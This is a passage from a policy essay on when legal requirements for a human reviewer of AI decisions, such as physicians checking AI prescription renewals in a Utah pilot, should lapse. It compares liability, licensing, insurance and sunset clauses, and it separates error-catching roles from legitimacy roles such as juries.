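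Suppose 1,000 patients need a renewal. If a physician must review each one, 800 patients get their medicine, and 4 of those renewals are wrong. If the AI works alone, 950 get it, and 19 are wrong. Removing the physician therefore means 150 more patients get their medicine, but it adds 15 wrong renewals. Patients as a whole are better off unless a wrong renewal does more than ten times as much harm as a missed one, which might be the case for a heart drug with dangerous side effects.

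These numbers are invented, but any real decision needs their equivalents. The number of people who go without is the easiest to leave out, because a clinic has a record of the patients it harmed but often none of those who gave up. A safeguard between the two extremes may also be cheaper. In the Utah pilot, pharmacists already handle the prescriptions, and Healthesystems reports that they can refer any AI renewal to a physician.

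### What each instrument can fix

Governments, employers and unions have several ways to keep a person in a role.

| Instrument | What it can fix | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | Stops competitors in the same jurisdiction from dropping the role | Secures a signature more easily than a careful review, and can outlast its purpose |
| Licensing | Sets a minimum standard and lets a board remove bad reviewers | Raises prices and lets a profession limit its own competition |
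| Liability | Makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes | Misses harm that victims can't detect or prove, or that the company can't afford |
| Insurance | Turns a rare, large loss into a regular premium | Needs past losses to set a price, and insurers may refuse the risk |
| Public procurement | Lets a government demand evidence before it buys | Covers only what the government buys, and the buyer may badly want the savings |
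| Labour contract | Gives workers time to adjust and a share of the savings | Puts members' jobs ahead of the public's needs, and eventually expires |
| International agreement | Stops countries from undercutting one another | Takes years to negotiate and may be impossible to verify |

For roles that exist to catch errors, liability and insurance have an important advantage over mandates because they adjust as machines improve, while a mandate stays the same until the legislature changes it. If a company pays for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to employ a reviewer only as long as the harm she prevents would cost more than she does. Roles that exist to make decisions legitimate need a mandate, because liability does much less to protect them. A payment can't replace what a defendant loses when wrongly denied a human jury.

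Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If an insurer offered a discount for physician review, its size would be a useful outside estimate of how much harm the review prevents. But many insurers are nervous about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. One fault in widely used software can injure thousands of people, and insurers find it hard to spread losses that happen at the same time.

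Licensing can also extend to machines, as it would under the Cicero Institute's model bill, but a board would still have to decide when a machine is good enough. A benefits office could refuse to buy software unless the company agreed to planted test cases and published the results. This would require no new law, but it wouldn't affect private insurers.

### Giving the requirement an expiry date

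In 1976 Colorado passed the first American sunset law, under which some state agencies would close on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them. Many states copied it and used it to review licensing boards. Yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in 2015 that states had removed licensing from an occupation only eight times in about 40 years. Members of a licensed profession have strong reasons to turn up and defend their licence, while customers who each pay a few dollars too much usually stay at home. An expiry date therefore needs other rules to support it:

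1. The law states what the role is meant to achieve and how to measure it.
2. The organisation regularly publishes its reviewers' catch rates and false override rates.
3. Researchers run a removal test at fixed intervals.
4. The requirement lapses on a set date unless the evidence supports renewal.
5. A body that neither the vendor nor the profession controls makes the decision.

Utah already does some of this. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies in its sandbox to publish quarterly how often human reviewers disagree with their AI, and how often the reviewers disagree with one another. The second figure provides a baseline for the first. If two physicians disagree with each other about 8 per cent of renewals, a 9 per cent rate of disagreement with the AI is hardly unusual. Each company must also submit a report by the end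 of the eleventh month, and can use it to argue for an extension or a change in the law.

These deadlines apply only to permission to do without the physician. The ordinary rule requiring a physician doesn't expire, so nobody has to show that it still helps. A fair system would require evidence for keeping the rule as well as for waiving it.

It would also avoid relying on either side to judge itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians at Doctronic produced the pilot's first five months of results, though the state has since begun an independent review. Professions have the same problem. North Carolina's dental board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people in the market it regulates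 is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

A fixed date is also too slow when software changes every few months. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun the whole test after any material change to the AI or its cases, but only recalculate if the cost of review changed. A law could similarly bring forward the next removal test after a major update. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recommend reviewing preserved roles yearly and automated ones quarterly, which is sensible because automating a role could do sudden harm.

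It would be reckless to let a grid controller's role expire automatically, because a few years without an emergency are almost no evidence of her value. Her role should continue by default until the company shows in simulated failures that it can recover without her.

### A prescription reviewer and a juror

Suppose a state requires a physician to review AI prescription renewals in order to prevent wrong ones. She catches 75 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of correct renewals. If a wrong renewal counts as 10 points of harm and a wrong refusal as 1, her review has the following effect on 10,000 requests:

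| Machine's error rate | Harm without review | Harm with review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 696 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 324 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 250 |

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the case for the requirement is strong. At 0.2 per cent, the requirement should lapse even if the physician works for free, because her wrong refusals do more harm than the errors she catches would have done. At 0.5 per cent, her review prevents about as much harm as 18 wrong renewals would cause, but at six minutes a case it takes 1,000 hours. The state then has to consider what she could do for other patients in that time. Her own rates may also change, so the tests need repeating.

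If tests showed that software convicts fewer innocent people than juries do, that would be a serious argument against juries, and the government should publish the figures. But it would not answer the legitimacy argument, because even perfectly accurate software can't stand trial itself. Organisational theorists distinguish an institution's effectiveness from its legitimacy, as Törnberg notes, and a clause that ended jury trials once software became more accurate would treat the two as the same. Voters might still decide that juries convict too many innocent people to be worth keeping, but they should decide this openly rather than let an expiry clause end jury trials automatically. The same goes for police officers whom a state keeps partly so that its rulers depend on people who can refuse orders.

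Professions will soon notice that they can avoid these tests by calling a role a matter of legitimacy. A good way to check such a claim is to ask whether the profession would keep a person in the role even if that person made more mistakes than the machine. Defenders of the jury can say yes, at least up to a point, and can give the defendant a reason. Keeping a person to decide who takes blood-pressure tablets is much harder to defend this way, because patients take them to avoid a stroke and gain nothing from a less accurate decision.
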